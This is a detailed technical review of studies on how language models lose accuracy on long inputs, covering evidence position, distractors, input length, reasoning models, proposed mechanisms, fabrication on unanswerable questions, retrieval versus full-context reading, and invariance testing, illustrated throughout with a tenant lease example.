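### The position of the evidence

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) made the effect of position well known. The researchers gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which held the answer, and moved that document around the input. Accuracy was highest when it was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. Results also varied by position on a second task, in which the model only had to return the value stored beside a given key in a long JSON file. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), no model in the original study used information equally well at every position.

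Later tests don't show the same curve. *HELMET* (2024) varied the position of the evidence in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models favoured text near the end, and often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models with the evidence at 11 positions and found no notable difference between positions. The models only had to find one sentence, which is easy, so position may still matter for harder questions. But a low score on a long document is no longer good evidence that the model missed information in the middle.

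### Passages that resemble the evidence

A distractor is text that resembles the evidence but does not support the gold answer. Clause 15.1 of the lease, which gives the landlord's notice period, is a distractor for a question about the tenant's.

Chroma measured the effect with a needle test, in which a model has to find a target passage, the needle, hidden in a long text. One question was about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the answer in the needle was to write every week. The researchers wrote four distractors that each changed a detail, such as attributing the advice to a professor or calling it the worst instead of the best. They inserted none, one or all four at random places in the text.

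A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The harm grew with input length, and some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others. When they failed, Claude models tended to report that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. For the lease, the first kind of failure would be "the lease doesn't state a notice period" and the second would be "three months", which the tenant is more likely to act on, though both are wrong.

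Chroma sells retrieval software, which shortens the model's input, so it benefits if customers think long inputs are unreliable. It published its code. The comparisons are sensibly designed but narrow, because the needle tests use only two questions across many models and input lengths.

Passages from unrelated documents can do similar harm. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) took 200 questions from each of two datasets, kept up to 256 tokens around each answer, and put unrelated passages in front until the input reached 2,048 tokens. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD, where each answer comes from a single passage, and from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA, where answers require combining facts from several passages.

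They conclude that added text lowers accuracy more on questions that require combining facts. But a 256-token window around the answer can cut off the other fact that the question depends on. A model given only that window may still guess correctly because it contains few names, and guessing becomes much harder when other passages add more. Part of the 27-point loss may come from this harder guessing.

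### Questions that share few words with the evidence

In an ordinary needle test, the question often repeats words from the needle, so the model can find the needle by matching them. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this help by using questions and needles that share very few words. In one example, the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

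GPT-4o scored 99.3% on this test with short texts and 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens. When the question and the needle shared words, long texts lowered scores much less. A distractor that shared words with the question lowered scores further. The researchers kept the needle within the last 2,000 tokens while adding text before it, and accuracy on the harder questions still fell, so the needle's position doesn't explain the decline.

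Chroma objects that 72.4% of the question-needle pairs in this test need outside knowledge, so a low score can reflect that need as well as the low similarity between question and needle. To test similarity separately, its researchers took two questions and wrote eight needles for each. All eight answered the question, but some matched its wording more closely than others, and the researchers measured this similarity with embeddings. On short inputs, the stronger models could find even the least similar needles. As the researchers added irrelevant text, accuracy fell faster for the less similar needles. The pairs hadn't changed, so their difficulty alone can't explain the fall.

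Given these results, the wording of a question probably matters more as the file grows, even when the whole lease is in the context window and no retriever can lose clause 14.2. A tenant might get the right answer from a two-page lease whether they ask how to "terminate" it or how to "get out of" it, but only get it with "terminate" when the lease is bound with the survey. A test of rewording on short files would then miss the problem.

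Neither study tested exactly this. Chroma kept its questions fixed and reworded the needles, whereas users reword their questions.

### Length when the model can recite the evidence

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of input length. They took short problems that models usually solve and split each into evidence and a question. Each input began with the evidence in one piece, followed by filler from Paul Graham's essays and then the question. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the evidence was the problem description, and the question included the four options.

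In a separate run, the model had to copy out the evidence and the question, and only an exact match counted. Llama-3.1-8B did this for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it. Its accuracy on the problems still fell from 63.2% to 39.0% with the filler. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model lost nearly two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

This doesn't quite prove that the model used the evidence and still failed, because a model may be able to copy a passage on request but make little use of it when asked only for an option number. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) checks this more directly by adapting the NoLiMa test so that the model must answer and cite the supporting sentence in the same response. A correct citation beside a wrong answer suggests that the model found the evidence but misused it. The paper attributes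 more of the errors to failing to find the evidence than to misusing it.

Du and colleagues next replaced the essays with whitespace, which has no content to distract the model. They then moved the whitespace in front of the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question. In another test, they put the filler back between the evidence and the question but masked it, so the model's calculations skipped it. The only remaining difference from the short problem was the larger distance between the evidence and the question.

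The table shows how many percentage points Llama's score fell with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler. The VarSum task is to add three numbers from a list of 50. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, supplied here with worked steps, and HumanEval contains programming tasks.

| Filler | VarSum | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| Whitespace in the middle | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
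| Whitespace in front | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Masked, in the middle | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 50.0 |

On MMLU, the kind of filler made little difference, so most of the loss seems to come from length. On VarSum, replacing the filler essays with whitespace reduced the loss by 37 points, and putting the evidence beside the question reduced it by another 28. The filler's content and the distance between the evidence and the question therefore caused most of the loss on that task.

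The masked results are harder to interpret. Llama's scores fell more with masking than with whitespace on all four tasks, by as much as 18 points on HumanEval, even though masking should leave the model less to process. A large masked gap is probably unlike anything in the model's training, which may itself lower the scores.

The researchers ran every experiment once. Without any filler, Mistral 7B, the other open model, scored between 64.2% and 70.6% on GSM8K in different parts of the paper. Differences of a few points may therefore be noise, but Llama's losses of about 20 points on MMLU are too large and consistent to be noise.

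### How far the headline figures apply

The paper's abstract gives a loss of 13.9% to 85% across five open and closed models, but the figures in the paper don't support this range for all five. The 85% figure is Llama's loss on VarSum with 30,000 tokens of essays. In that condition, its exact recitation had also fallen from 100% to 83%. The 13.9% figure is Mistral's loss on MMLU at 7,500 tokens. Llama's largest loss on GSM8K with essays was 12.3 points, which is below the range.

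Du and colleagues tested the three closed models only with whitespace. They did not measure these models' recitation, partly because the models sometimes refused to recite from a long input. GPT-4o lost between 0 and 8.5 points, depending on the task and the length. Gemini 2.0 lost up to 11 points on HumanEval but gained 6 to 9 on GSM8K. The effect seems small and uneven, and some of it may be noise between runs.

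Claude's MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. That is well below what guessing would give, so the model was probably refusing or answering in the wrong form on many questions. Claude's rows for VarSum and HumanEval are also identical in all four figures, which suggests an error. The VarSum row is probably the wrong one, because a score of 90.2% fits HumanEval's 164 problems, while the other models' VarSum scores are whole percentages, as they would be with 100 problems. The model version is also unclear, since it is Claude 3.5 in the table but Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text.

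Two other papers reach different conclusions about length. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models many small items to process in one prompt. Success rates stayed about the same when the researchers added filler to every item, raising the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens. The filler was probably easy to ignore, because it consisted of simple stock sentences labeled as irrelevant.

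In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), accuracy on logic problems at the lowest depth of reasoning fell from 99.1% with a median input of 133 tokens to 85.5% with a median of 2,604. The longer inputs served several questions at once, so some of the extra text may have acted as distractors.

### Models that reason before answering

Du and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the MMLU prompt required an immediate answer. A model that reasons at length could in principle return to the evidence and check its work. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models by putting text from Shakespeare's plays in front of a problem. The complete problem came last, so the model didn't have to search for it. The table shows accuracy with and without the added text.

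| Model | Olympiad mathematics | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% → 67.8% | 85.1% → 82.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% → 67.0% | 84.1% → 82.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% → 64.0% | 78.3% → 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% → 80.3% | 89.6% → 89.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% → 70.8% | 81.6% → 78.0% |

The effect also occurs in reasoning models, but its size varies greatly. Gpt-oss-120b lost over 20 points on the science questions, and Gemini lost none. Gemini's loss in mathematics was 10 of 400 problems, which could be chance.

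All five models wrote less reasoning when the irrelevant text was present. On the science questions, gpt-oss-120b averaged 3,711 tokens of reasoning with the irrelevant text and 10,762 without it. In an analysis of Qwen3-32B, the reasoning before the first candidate answer was 12% shorter, and the reasoning after it, where the model would check that answer, was 36% shorter.

To test whether the added text caused this, the researchers took reasoning that was almost finished, deleted its last 64 tokens, and had the model rewrite them. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time without the Shakespeare and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. The preceding reasoning was the same in both cases, so the added text must have caused the difference.

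Less checking explains only part of the loss. When Rodionov and colleagues told Gemma to check everything again, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare still in the input and to 71.8% with it removed. They also trained a smaller model, Olmo 3 7B, to keep reasoning at its usual length. It did, but adding irrelevant text still lowered its accuracy on another set of mathematics problems from 96.1% to 93.8%.

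NoLiMa also found that earlier reasoning models did worse as inputs grew longer, on a task closer to document question-answering than olympiad mathematics is. In a more detailed test of two models, Rodionov and colleagues found that the loss was mainly on medium and hard problems. A longer input may therefore affect looking up a notice period less than working out the last day on which a tenant can give notice, which requires combining clauses about the end date, the notice period and the delivery of letters.

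### Three possible mechanisms

The first proposed explanation is that attention spreads over more tokens. The attention weights that a model gives to earlier tokens add up to 1, so additional text competes with the evidence. Suppose one evidence token has a score d points higher than n filler tokens, which all score the same. The evidence then receives this share of the attention:

```
share = e^d / (e^d + n)
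```

With d = 10, the share is 96% among 1,000 filler tokens and 42% among 30,000. With d = 7, the corresponding shares are 52% and 4%. These values are invented, and a real model combines many such calculations. But if shared words raise the evidence's score, the formula explains why accuracy falls more as the input grows when the question shares few words with the evidence. Modarressi and colleagues explain their results in a similar way.

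Dhara and Sheth use a cruder formula that ignores the content of the text. It sets the evidence's share of attention equal to its share of the tokens, which is 12.5% for 256 tokens out of 2,048. For a question that needs two facts, they square the share, which gives 1.6%. GPT-4.1's accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about half, far less than either figure implies. Models evidently give relevant text much more attention than its length alone would predict.

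In the masking experiment, Llama still lost 21 points on MMLU even though the masked filler received no attention, so the spreading of attention can't be the only cause.

This points to position encoding, which is how a model represents the order of its tokens. Many models, including Llama and Qwen, use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates the numbers representing each token by angles that depend on its position. The attention between two tokens therefore depends partly on the distance between them. Masked filler increases the distance between the evidence and the question but receives no attention. Whitespace in front of the evidence can receive attention but leaves the evidence and the question side by side. Llama lost accuracy in both conditions, which gives some support to both distance and attention to the added tokens as causes.

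Changing the position encoding helps, but scores still fall as the input grows. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) adjusts RoPE according to the question. On NoLiMa, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. With or without the adjustment, the score fell by about half between the two lengths.

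Wang and colleagues calculate that RoPE should fail at about 49% of Qwen2.5-7B's context window, close to the 43% at which they place the drop. This agreement is weak evidence that RoPE causes the drop, because the calculation assumes a single typical rotation speed, while RoPE uses many at once, and they did not measure the model's attention.

The remaining explanation is that models see too few long training examples in which the answer could be anywhere. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tested this by training Mistral 7B on synthetic questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, with the answer in a segment of about 128 tokens. The researchers report that this greatly reduced the drop in accuracy for answers in the middle of the input, but that doesn't prove that a lack of such training caused the drop.

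The effects of training and position encoding are hard to separate, because a model can only learn to handle long distances from texts that contain them. Better training on long texts might explain why the closed models were less affected by whitespace, but their developers don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to check. None of the three mechanisms directly explains why reasoning models check their answers less, and Rodionov and colleagues don't propose one that does.

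### Reciting the evidence before answering

If the model can copy the evidence accurately, it can answer from the copy. Du and colleagues first ask the model to write out the relevant passages word for word, then start a new prompt containing only those passages and the question. For the lease, the model should first copy out clause 14.2, and would then answer from that clause without the survey in its prompt.

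On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The conditions were ideal, since the evidence was one block at the start of the input. GPT-4o gained less on two question-answering tasks from RULER, an established test of long inputs:

| Task and method | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA1, direct answer | 90.4% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
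| QA1, recitation first | 92.2% | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| QA2, direct answer | 71.2% | 68.4% | 63.2% |
| QA2, recitation first | 73.2% | 72.4% | 65.4% |

Recitation made GPT-4o somewhat more accurate at most lengths, with the largest gain, 4 points, on QA2 at 32,000 tokens. It also helped at 4,000 tokens, so part of the gain has little to do with long inputs. Between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, accuracy on QA2 fell by 8.0 points without recitation and by 7.8 points with it, so the method hardly reduced the decline.

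One likely reason is that the model still has to find the evidence in the full input before copying it. If it copies only clause 15.1, the second prompt contains the landlord's notice period but not the tenant's. Du and colleagues left the open models out of the RULER results because such failures lowered the models' accuracy.

In Chroma's tests on 306 questions about past conversations, every model did better with about 300 tokens of relevant text than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. The gap suggests how much answers could improve if a separate step selected the evidence perfectly. Letting the models reason first improved results with both inputs but did not close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give two dates, although both were there.

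Shortening the input without considering the question can make answers worse. LLMLingua-2, a program that compresses text by deleting words it rates as unimportant, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average NoLiMa score from 28.5% to 19.7% in tests reported in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*. It probably deleted some of the words the answers depended on.

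## How much accuracy is lost as documents grow

Distractors, wording, the position of the evidence and length itself can each lower accuracy on a long input. Studies of the combined effect report losses from a few percentage points to more than half of a model's score, depending on the model, the task and the range of lengths.

### 35 models on documents with known facts

In March 2026, Roig published results for 35 open-weight models that answered questions about sets of documents totalling 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens. Because the facts came from a database, Roig could mark every answer with fixed rules instead of an LLM judge.

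Some questions ask for a fact from one document, and others require the model to count, add or compare facts across several. The rest have no answer, because they ask about something that appears nowhere in the documents or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the share of these unanswerable questions to which the model gives a specific answer.

| Input length | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% |
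|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 7 |
| 128K | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 5 |
| 200K | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B) | 0 |

Across the 26 models tested at both 32K and 128K, accuracy on the whole test fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. The only model that improved was a very small one that answered less than 30% of questions correctly at both lengths. The 11 models also tested at 200K lost an average of 23.9 points between 32K and 200K.

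The last row of the table looks worse than it should because Roig left models out of the longer tests if they didn't support the length. Of the five models below 10% at 128K, only Qwen3 Next ran at 200K. GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rate at both shorter lengths, was among those left out. Comparing the same 11 models at every length avoids this problem. Their median fabrication rate was 23% at 32K, 22% at 128K and 41% at 200K, so fabrication rose sharply only at the longest length. GLM 4.6 changed the most, from 7.0% to 13.8% and then 69.5%.

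The published scores don't support Roig's claim that fabrication drives much of the loss of accuracy between 32K and 128K. They imply that about a third of the test questions have no answer in the documents, so the 12.2-point rise in Llama 3.3 70B's fabrication rate accounts for only about 4 of the 28.3 points of accuracy it lost. The model lost the rest on questions that the documents do answer.

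Accuracy fell most on questions that combine several documents. Between 32K and 200K tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's score fell from 93% to 61% on these questions and from 93% to 82% on single-document questions. Longer inputs contained more documents, so questions that required counting across them may also have involved more items to count.

Long inputs also caused some models to repeat themselves until they reached the output limit. This hardly ever happened at 32K. At 128K, Llama 3.1 8B repeated itself this way in 14% of its answers at temperature 0 and in 2% at temperature 1, because more randomness helps a model break out of a loop. But temperature 0 still gave the best accuracy in 60% of the combinations of model, length and hardware.

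Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a company that sells AI software to businesses, and the test uses Roig's own method. Nobody has repeated the study with a different method. The documents were in English and made from templates, and the study didn't test commercial models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. The accuracy and fabrication figures come from the temperature setting that worked best for each model, so a company that hasn't tested several settings should expect slightly worse results.

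### Finding a fact and declining to invent one

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts. At 32K, they answered 91% and 90% of the single-document questions correctly. But GLM 4.5 Air fabricated an answer to 3.4% of the questions that had none, and Llama did so for 49.5%.

Questions that a document answers and questions that it doesn't answer test different abilities. If a tenant asks what notice the guarantor must give and the lease has no guarantor, the model has to establish that no clause applies and say so, even though clause 14.2 contains a plausible "two months". A question about the tenant's own notice doesn't test this, because the lease answers it. An assistant that always gave a specific answer could find every fact in the lease and still fabricate whenever the lease had no answer, while one that always replied "the lease doesn't say" would never fabricate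 but would find nothing.

In practice the two abilities are related, since the seven models with the lowest fabrication rates all found more than 91% of the facts. But finding facts well doesn't guarantee a low fabrication rate, and neither does being a larger model. The 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 had fabrication rates of 40%, 50% and 27%, respectively. Roig concludes that whether a model declines to answer depends mainly on its training. This is plausible, but the study didn't examine how any of the models were trained.

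The fabrication rate is the share of questions about missing information that a model answers with something invented. For the typical model in this study, it was about 25% at 32K. If one in twenty questions were about something missing from the documents, that model would fabricate about 1.3% of all its answers. The percentage would be far higher at a company whose users often ask about missing things, for example to check whether a contract has a particular clause.

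### Eight lengths, up to a million tokens

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) covers longer inputs and commercial models. It tests 26 models at eight input lengths, doubling from 8K to 1M tokens. The benchmark has seven kinds of task, most with about 100 questions at each length, and two further tests that use documents at their natural length.

For each kind of task, the researchers plot the model's score against the length of the input and calculate the area under the curve (AUC). They join neighbouring points with straight lines, add up the areas, and divide by the whole range of lengths:

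```
AUC = sum of (L[i+1] − L[i]) × (s[i] + s[i+1]) / 2
      divided by (L[last] − L[first])
```

Here L is an input length and s is the score at that length. A perfectly steady model gets the same AUC as its score. For any other model, the result depends heavily on the longest inputs, because the gaps between the lengths keep doubling. The score at 512K has the largest weight, since it affects the two widest gaps. Its weight is (1,024 − 256) / (2 × 1,016), or 37.8%. These are all the weights:

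| Length | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 9.4% | 18.9% | 37.8% | 25.2% |

The scores at 512K and 1M carry 63% of the weight in the AUC, and the five scores up to 128K together carry 18%. A model that scored 90 at every length up to 128K and 30 at every length beyond would have a plain average of 67.5 but an AUC of 41. That AUC would matter little to a company whose longest file has 100,000 tokens.

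The researchers therefore also report an AUC for 8K to 128K alone. The overall score for each range is the harmonic mean of three averages, one each for basic operations such as retrieval, applied tasks such as question-answering, and the tests at natural length. On average, the overall score was 24.3% lower for the full range than for the shorter one. The drop was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6, at 8.5%, and largest for GLM-4.7 without reasoning, at 60.5%.

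These percentages understate the effect of length because both scores include the same result from the natural-length tests. Without those tests, the loss would be about 13% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 72% for GLM-4.7.

The losses also depended on the task. Performance fell most on retrieval and question-answering, and generally fell little on understanding program code. Several models remained almost as good at learning a classification from labelled examples in the input. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still had an AUC of 98 on that task over the full range, while its AUC for retrieval fell from 85 to 50.

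### Did GPT-5.2 fail, or did it receive only part of the text?

GPT-5.2 dropped from fourth place over the shorter range to eighth over the full range. Its AUC fell from 88.2 to 47.3 on retrieval and from 74.9 to 30.5 on question-answering. But if an input was too long for a model's context window, the test software cut out the middle, so the model may never have received the passage it needed.

The retrieval task is the eight-needle version of Multi-Round Co-reference Resolution (MRCR). The input is a long conversation in which a user asks a model for pieces of writing, such as poems and essays, on various topics. Eight of the requests are the same, for example for a poem about tapirs, and each gets a different poem. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of the eight, such as the third, so it has to keep track of their order as well as find the poems about tapirs.

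Huang and colleagues don't give GPT-5.2's context window. If it were 400,000 tokens, for example, cutting the input to fit would remove about a quarter of the text at 512K and 62% at 1M. If GPT-5.2 did as well as before whenever the requested poem remained and failed whenever it didn't, its AUC would fall from 88 to about 67, a drop roughly half as large as the one reported. The effect of the cut could be larger, because removing some of the earlier poems changes which one appears to be the third.

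GPT-5.2's score for learning from labelled examples stayed at 98, which fits this explanation. An input with thousands of examples still has plenty after a cut, but a single poem that has been cut can't be recovered. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a similar pattern of scores, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the cut caused the fall. The researchers acknowledge that scores beyond 128K reflect both real weakness and inputs too long for the model. The fall is therefore poor evidence of how well GPT-5.2 uses the text it receives.

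Truncated input may also affect the 60.5% loss for GLM-4.7, whose overall score at a single length fell from 30.1 at 128K to 7.0 at 256K. Truncation is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Roig ran GLM-4.7 at 200K, so its window holds at least that much, and at most about a quarter of a 256K input would be missing. Roig also found that the model's accuracy fell from 83% at 128K to 57% at 200K, where the input should have been complete.

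If a document assistant cuts the middle out of a contract, a user who asks about a notice clause in the missing part would get a wrong answer or none. A larger context window or a search index could fix that failure, but a model that overlooks text inside its window needs a different remedy.

### Near-perfect retrieval

More recent models do much better on the eight-needle test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model in September 2026, these are the scores of its two latest models:

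| Input length | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256K–512K | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512K–1M | 73.8% | 96.3% |

In *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges with long context processing". He had not tried the model and was relying on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI ran the tests itself, reported the best score at any level of reasoning effort, and gave no results for competitors' models. It also used a second version of MRCR, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those in ATLAS.

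Even with those reservations, an improvement from 73.8% to 96.3% between two models from the same company is large, so older results on long inputs, including most of those above, probably overstate how often the best current models fail to find a passage. But MRCR is the only long-context test in the announcement, and it tests whether a model can find one passage that the question describes precisely. Questions that require checking every part of the input could still be hard.

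### Decoys and questions about the whole input

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, July 2026) shows that a simple search can quickly become hard. In its benchmark, a model receives a list of about 26,000 random strings (128K tokens) and must find five neighbouring strings that meet a condition. In the easiest version, each string has to contain certain letters. GPT-5.4 got 95% of these right, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 93%, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 87%. All of Claude's failures were refusals.

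In the harder versions, the five strings have to be in alphabetical order. With real words, "apple, bread, cloud, delta, eagle" would qualify. "Apple, cloud, bread, delta, eagle" would be a decoy, because one pair is the wrong way round. The table gives the accuracy of the same three models, all with high reasoning effort:

| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find five in order | 97% | 62% | 43% |
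| The same, with eight decoys scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| The same, with the decoys next to the target | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| Find the longest run in order | 23% | 12% | 2% |

The scattered and adjacent decoys were of the same kind and number, so their content can't explain the difference in accuracy. Jain and Velingker suggest that adjacent decoys form a distinctive region, which makes them easier for the model to locate, while scattered decoys have to be found and checked separately.

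In the last row, the list is the same but the question is different. A model that has found five strings in order can stop, but one looking for the longest run has to check the whole list and remember the best run so far. "Does any lease in this folder require three months' notice?" and "Which lease has the longest notice period?" differ in the same way.

The main cause of failure was running out of output tokens, since each model could write at most 16,000, including its reasoning. When GPT-5.4 could write 128,000 tokens, its accuracy on the basic alphabetical task rose from 62% to 92%. Its accuracy on the harder versions also rose, but stayed below its accuracy on the basic one. With the larger limit, replacing the list with 60,000 shorter strings lowered its accuracy from 92% to 10%, although the list's length in tokens stayed the same. The number of places to check can therefore matter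 more than the length in tokens.

Scattered decoys reduced accuracy much less in lists made from the words of real documents. Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 49%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%, and Gemini rose from 6% to 11%. The paper's statement that performance "uniformly crashes" as difficulty increases is therefore too strong. People also rarely ask a document assistant about alphabetical order, so the benchmark is better evidence of which changes make a search harder than of how often real answers are wrong.

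### Whole document or retrieved passages

If reading a long input lowers accuracy, selecting the relevant passages first should help, as long as the selection is good. The earlier comparisons disagreed. Supplying the full text worked better than retrieval in a test on novels, but worse in one on annual reports. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer idea of how much accuracy depends on the selection.

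In one study, 18 models answered 1,462 multiple-choice questions about 94 online discussions with a median length of about 73,000 tokens. The answers depend on who replied to whom and how the argument developed. Given the whole discussion, the models answered 43.9% correctly on average, where guessing would give 25%. The average rose to 55.0% when the models received only the part that the question's author had marked as evidence. Human readers of the full discussions scored 72.4%.

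The researchers also tried 22 methods that a real product could use, including keyword search, embedding search, retrieving whole branches of the discussion, and various instructions for reasoning. Their average scores ranged from 37.2% to 44.7%. Retrieval could therefore have added at most 0.8 points to the score for reading everything, while a perfect selection added 11.1. Questions about the shape of a discussion are unusually hard for retrieval because their words often appear throughout the thread. Retrieval should work better for a question about a notice period.

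Even with perfect evidence selection, 45% of the answers were wrong, so much of the difficulty was in interpreting the evidence. Better retrieval or a longer context window can't remove that difficulty.

Retrieval has a clearer advantage in cost. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so these are the input costs of one question, before the charge for the answer:

| What the model receives | Tokens | Input cost |
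|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 16,000 | $0.16 |
| The whole 40-page lease | 20,000 | $0.20 |
| A file of 128K tokens | 128,000 | $1.28 |
| A file of a million tokens | 1,000,000 | $10.00 |

The first row uses the limit in OpenAI's guide to its older file search. For the lease, retrieval would save four cents, which isn't worth the risk of missing clause 14.2. For the largest file, it would cut the cost by a factor of more than 60. Further questions about the same file may cost less than the table shows, because OpenAI has a separate price for text stored from an earlier request. The table leaves out the cost of building and running a search index.

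### Dividing the work with code and separate calls

Retrieval works poorly for questions that depend on every part of the input. If a property company asks how many of its 3,000 leases require two months' notice, the 20 most relevant passages can't provide the answer. An assistant that can run programs could instead split the files, ask a model about each one, and count the results with code.

Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, compared Claude Code and their own product, Volt, with Claude Opus 4.6 reading the whole input directly. Both assistants used Opus 4.6 as their main model. In Claude Code, the model decides how to split up the work and writes its own scripts. Volt has a built-in function that sends each item to a model in a separate call and repeats the call if the answer has the wrong form. The main model then writes a script to add up the answers.

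The tasks came from OOLONG, a benchmark for aggregation. In one of them, the input was a list of 3,182 short questions, and the model had to count how many belonged to a particular category. On average, Opus 4.6 scored about 46 out of 100 by reading directly, Claude Code scored 70.3 and Volt scored 74.8. The table shows how many points each assistant gained over direct reading:

| Input length | Claude Code | Volt |
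|---|---|---|
| 8K | +13.1 | +11.2 |
| 16K | +26.3 | +25.0 |
| 256K | +8.5 | +18.5 |
| 512K | +29.8 | +42.4 |
| 1M | +47.0 | +51.3 |

Direct reading scored below 20 at the longest lengths, which explains the large gains there. But both assistants also gained more than 10 points at 8K, where length should hardly be a problem, so part of the benefit must come from classifying the items separately or counting with a program.

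There is much stronger evidence that both assistants beat direct reading than that Volt beats Claude Code. Ehrlich and Blackman were testing their own product, Volt. They left out tasks where an assistant had recognized the test data, and including those tasks cuts Volt's average lead from 4.5 points to 2.3. They could not make the same check for direct reading, so its scores may be too high and the gains in the table too small.

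Dividing the work this way can be expensive, though the paper gives no costs. The list of 3,182 questions came to about 131,000 tokens. If each call included 100 tokens of instructions, that would add 318,000 tokens, bringing the total to more than three times the original input. Both assistants could use Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, for the separate calls, which should lower the price per token but not the number of tokens.

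## Building variants that leave the correct answer unchanged

A drop in accuracy means little unless the changed question or file has the same correct answer as the original. Suppose a tester rewords "What notice must the tenant give?" as "How long does the tenant have to leave?" An assistant that answers the two questions differently may be right both times, but the test records a failure.

### Added sentences and invariance tests

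*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) describes an early test of this kind. It used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and added a misleading sentence to the end of the paragraph without rewording the question or the original text. In one example, the paragraph says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the added sentence says that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. A model asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII answered "John Elway" before the sentence was added and "Jeff Dean" afterwards.

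They chose added sentences because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, which makes reliable paraphrasing hard. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A program changes the question, replacing some words with opposites and names or numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
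3. About 50 grammar rules combine the two into a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five people each correct the statement, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

The main test tried every approved sentence on the model and kept the one that led to the worst answer. Across 16 models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, compared with 46.6 when one approved sentence was chosen at random. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with the random sentence and to 79.5 with the worst one. Much of the larger drop in people's scores comes from the selection, because when up to five versions are shown to different people, someone is likely to get one wrong. Similarly, if a document assistant answers with some randomness and a tester reports only the worst of five rewordings, part of the loss is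 chance.

Jia and Liang also checked 100 of one model's failures by hand. The added sentence could count as an answer in only one of them, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed the invariance test from software engineering. It checks only that the output stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter. Their tool, CheckList, also supports directional tests, in which the output must change in a known way. They applied it to BERT, a language model from before the chatbot era, trained to answer SQuAD questions. Swapping two neighbouring letters in the question changed 11.6% of its answers, and adding an irrelevant sentence to the paragraph changed 9.8%.

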